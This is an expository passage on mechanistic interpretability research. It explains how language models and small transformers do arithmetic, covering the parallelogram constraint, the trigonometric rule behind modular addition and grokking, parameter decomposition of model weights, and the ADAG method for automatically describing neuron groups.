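Almost no feature represents the full answer to an arithmetic problem until the last few layers. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the model combines several rough heuristics instead of following one procedure. This agrees with earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics".

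### The parallelogram constraint

The model needs features like "_6 + _9" because a feature can't detect a particular sum directly from the two numbers. Let h(x, y) be a feature's input, before its threshold, when the numbers are x and y. If each number makes its own separate contribution, then

h(x, y) = p(x) + q(y) + c

for some functions p and q and a constant c. Now take two pairs, (x, y) and (z, w), and swap their second numbers. The total stays the same:

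h(x, y) + h(z, w) = h(x, w) + h(z, y)

Both sides equal p(x) + p(z) + q(y) + q(w) + 2c. If the feature is active on both original pairs, each term on the left is above the threshold t, so both sides are greater than 2t. At least one term on the right must then be above t, so the feature is also active on at least one of the swapped pairs. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

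A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. By the constraint, it would also be active on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which sums to 5. For the same reason, no single neuron can compute the exclusive "or" of two names. It would have to be active when either name occurs alone, so it would also be active when both occur or when neither does.

A "_6 + _9" feature satisfies the constraint, because swapping the second numbers of 36 + 59 and 16 + 29 gives 36 + 29 and 16 + 59, where the numbers still end in 6 and 9. The feature can follow the same rule as the full-name neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1), where a is 1 if the first number ends in 6 and b is 1 if the second ends in 9. A feature in a later layer can then detect sums ending in 5 by adding up ten such features, from "_0 + _5" to "_9 + _6". Ameisen and colleagues call these lookup-table features, since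 each stores one entry of an addition table.

The constraint forces the model to have some intermediate step, but not necessarily a lookup table. The proof also assumes that the contribution of one number doesn't depend on the other. That is true if the attention patterns and normalisation divisors are the same for all four pairs, but in the real model they can vary with the numbers.

### Suppressing a digit

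Ameisen and colleagues tested the account by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the feature for a final 6 or a final 9 weakened the whole final-digit path and left the rough-size path mostly intact. Suppressing the low-precision features for the two numbers did the reverse. These results support the claim that the model computes the two kinds of information separately.

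The wrong answers are harder to explain. With "_6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit is still correct, and 8 is the final digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such numbers.

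The intervention is outside the domain of the plots, so its result doesn't refute them. A transcoder feature is never negative on a real prompt, which means no pair of numbers produces the state the researchers created. Predicting 98 or 91 would require describing how later features respond to activations that never occur naturally.

### The trigonometric rule

Two years earlier, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) had written out a much more compact rule for a smaller model in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They studied one-layer transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 equals 7, and the domain consists of 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers.

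The network turns addition into rotation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps:

1. The network has a few key frequencies ω = 2πk/113, each with a different whole number k. For each one, the embedding represents a as cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and b in the same way.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum, using cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb) and the matching identity for the sine.
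3. The output matrices give each possible answer c a logit proportional to cos(ω(a + b − c)), added up over the key frequencies.

The cosine is largest when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest logit. With k = 1 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and its nearest neighbours score 0.9985, so even a small error could change which answer scores highest. A second frequency helps because answers that are close at one frequency can be far apart at another. At k = 28, those neighbours score 0.014.

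Here the intermediate stage consists of the products in the second step instead of a lookup table. An attribution score for *a* on one pair would show neither the products nor the frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues found the periodic patterns in the network's weights and activations. They also ran ablations in Fourier space, removing chosen frequencies instead of neurons. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports three to eight frequencies in these networks.

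The rule also helped explain how the network learns. Small networks on this task first memorise the training examples and only much later, and quite suddenly, start to answer new ones correctly, a pattern researchers call grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the rule, they could measure how much of the trigonometric mechanism was present at each stage of training. The mechanism grew gradually, well before the sudden improvement, and the network removed its memorised answers afterwards.

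The trigonometric rule mainly leaves out what the network has memorised. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* separates the rule's contribution from memorisation by projecting the logits onto the directions the rule predicts. Treating everything else as memorisation relies on the paper's hypothesis that no third kind of circuit matters for the loss.

### Other networks, other rules

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reviews work that named the trigonometric rule the "Clock" and found that networks trained on the same task with different settings learn qualitatively different mechanisms. Some one-layer networks without attention use all 56 frequencies available for a modulus of 113, while transformers use far fewer. Two networks can therefore agree on all 12,769 answers and still compute them differently, so a rule that has been checked in one network has to be checked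 again in the next.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition and extends the approach to other group operations, such as combining permutations. In this more general version, the network represents each element as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applied the test to an image generator that produces a picture of the sum. It projected the MLP activations onto the directions that lead to each target image, and the trigonometric identities explained the results well. It did this only in the simplest setting, where each number has a single picture and the model generates the answer in one step.

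Large language models may use a partly similar method. Ameisen and colleagues discuss work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found subspaces that track a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only those subspaces preserved much of the models' performance on addition. But Claude 3.5 Haiku also has important features for numbers that start with certain digits, such as 95, which can't be described simply in terms of frequencies.

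### Proving that a rule is accurate enough

A rule with a known error can be used to prove that a model is accurate. Suppose the rule always gives the correct answer a logit at least m higher than any other, and each of the network's logits is within ε of the rule's. Then the gap in the network is at least m − 2ε, so the network gets every answer right if ε is less than m/2.

The trigonometric rule shows how much m can vary. If all frequencies have a strength of 1, then:

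| Frequencies | Logit of the correct answer | Highest wrong logit | Error the proof tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.9985 | Less than 0.0008 |
| All 56 | 56 | −0.5 | Less than 28.25 |

If the error is small enough on only some of the inputs, their share is a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy.

This argument is unnecessary for a modulus of 113, because running the network on all 12,769 pairs is already a proof. It would be useful for domains too large to list, but there the researcher has to derive ε from the weights without running every input. An attribution score can't supply ε, since it applies to one input at a time.

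### Splitting up the weights

Most of what a language model does has no known formula to look for, unlike modular addition. Parameter decomposition is meant to find the parts of a mechanism without guessing its form in advance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq et al.) argues that using transcoders involves such a guess, because they replace an MLP with a much wider layer that often has different nonlinear units. Such a layer can compute functions that the original architecture can't. Explanations in terms of transcoder features are also hard to translate back into the model's weights, which makes it hard to edit the model precisely or predict its behaviour on a different kind of text.

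Their alternative is to write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Here V_c is the direction that piece c reads from, U_c is the direction it writes to, and Δ is whatever the pieces leave out. On any input vector x, the piece adds (V_c · x) U_c to the output, which is an exact functional description of the piece. Any subset of the pieces is also a valid set of weights for the original architecture.

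A matrix can be split in endless ways, so the method looks for a split in which only a few pieces are needed on any given input. The original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients, which measure only local effects, to judge which pieces were needed. Later versions test this by intervening on the model. Stochastic parameter decomposition trains a separate network to predict which pieces are unnecessary and checks the prediction by removing them to random degrees. The 2026 version adds an adversary that searches for the combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal does the most damage.

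Removing any combination of unnecessary pieces, not just all of them at once, must leave the output unchanged. Suppose one piece raises a logit by 1 and another lowers it by 1. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as necessary.

Without this requirement, one could invent a separate piece for each training example that reproduces the model's output on that example alone. The result would match the model perfectly on the training data but contain no information about how the model works.

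### What the language-model study found

Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these were ever needed, with an average of 205 per token position. The table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model without Δ. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

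| Pieces used | Loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary pieces removed to random degrees | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each piece scaled by its estimated importance | 2.99 | 9% |

The decomposition also fails against a determined adversary. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. So removing some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces completely changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete robustness would be too strict a requirement, because an adversary can also exploit random interference in parts the model isn't using. They have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

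Parameter decomposition had a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective, but it had no consistent lead when the objectives were matched. Giving parameter decomposition more pieces to work with did not increase the number it used, so it avoided a common problem seen in larger transcoders, which split their features into narrower ones.

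The adversary was most informative on one prompt, "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces this prediction depends on, once with an adversary and once without.

| Search | Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with the rest removed | With the rest removed adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| With adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
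| Without adversary | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The six pieces form two paths. One carries the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and the other detects "lost" and promotes object pronouns. Together they make "her" even more likely than the full model does, but they don't fully explain the prediction because they don't suppress the other computations that lead to different words, as the last column shows. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the same problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by masking out everything else.

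The connections between pieces in these graphs are still gradient scores. Each score is the earlier piece's activation times a slope times the piece's estimated importance. Bushnaq and colleagues write that such a graph "does not represent the functional relationship between upstream and downstream nodes". Nobody could compute the model's output from it. Each piece has an exact linear rule, but the pieces interact through the neurons' activation functions and the softmax, and the study has only preliminary results on those interactions.

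The study came closer to writing out a function within an attention layer. One query piece and one key piece are active on almost every token, and their contribution to the attention score depends on the distance between the tokens. It is largest for recent tokens and weak or negative for distant ones. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces changed little. This rule has inputs and an output and is supported by an intervention, but it covers only one contribution to the score.

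Bushnaq and colleagues also tested a description by editing the model. They chose a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons and changed the direction it writes to, so that it promoted the letter "o". The edited model turned emoticons into surprised faces, as intended. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on 10 examples had fewer side effects on the surrounding text but more elsewhere. The researchers say they picked this example because the model had pieces devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

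### Automatic descriptions

A model has far too many parts for people to describe each one by hand. ADAG, by Arora and colleagues, automates the descriptions for groups of neurons. It uses the attribution graph to compute an attribution profile for each neuron, which consists of two lists. One contains every input token's attribution score for the neuron's activation, and the other contains the neuron's attribution score for each likely next token.

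Researchers more often look at the text just before the token where a neuron is most active. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained neurons well only in the first three layers, so a profile that covers the whole prompt is an improvement.

ADAG then groups neurons whose profiles are similar. For each pair, it compares the two input lists and the two output lists, and takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities, which keeps neurons with opposite effects apart. If two neurons respond to the same tokens (input similarity 0.9) but promote different answers (output similarity 0.1), their combined similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5.

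Finally, one language model writes a description of each group, and a second model uses it to predict the scores in the profile. The quality of a description is the correlation between the predicted and actual scores. For eight groups that researchers had identified by hand, the results were:

| Description by | Input scores | Output scores |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Language model, best of 20 attempts | 0.77 | 0.81 |

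The comparison favours the language model because ADAG picks the best of 20 attempts using the same measure the table reports. ADAG also seems to test descriptions on the same prompts it used to write them, so the correlations don't show how well a description would predict new cases.

Arora and colleagues also tested the groups by steering. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin" with 96.5% probability. Setting the "Dallas Texas" group to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Setting the "capital city first token" group to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Both results fit the labels, but removing most of the other groups had little effect.

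Some labels are less reliable. The paper labels the same group "western state capitals" in one table and "Montana capitals" in another. In the experiment on harmful medical advice, doubling the activity of a group labelled "safety refusal trigger" raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 66%, though a group that triggers refusals would be expected to lower it.

Even an accurate ADAG description states a group's role, not the function it computes. It names the tokens that tend to contribute to the group and the answers the group tends to promote. It doesn't specify how the tokens combine, what threshold they have to reach or how active the group will be on a new prompt. The numerical test doesn't provide this information either, because the second model predicts attribution scores, and different functions can have the same scores.

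Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to addition, where a function is easier to recognise. They traced all 10,000 two-digit problems in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, sorted the neurons into 256 groups, and plotted each group's attribution score for every pair of numbers. The plots showed patterns that the labels left out. For example, a group labelled "sums near 42" also had high scores for sums near 140.

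On the problem 18 + 24, zeroing or doubling any one group never changed the top answer, 42. There were smaller effects in the expected direction. For instance, removing a group for even sums gave the odd answers 41 and 43 a combined probability of 4.3%. If the model adds by combining many overlapping heuristics, it isn't surprising that no single group is essential, but steering one group at a time is then a weak test of the descriptions. A stronger test would remove several groups together and predict the resulting wrong answer in advance.
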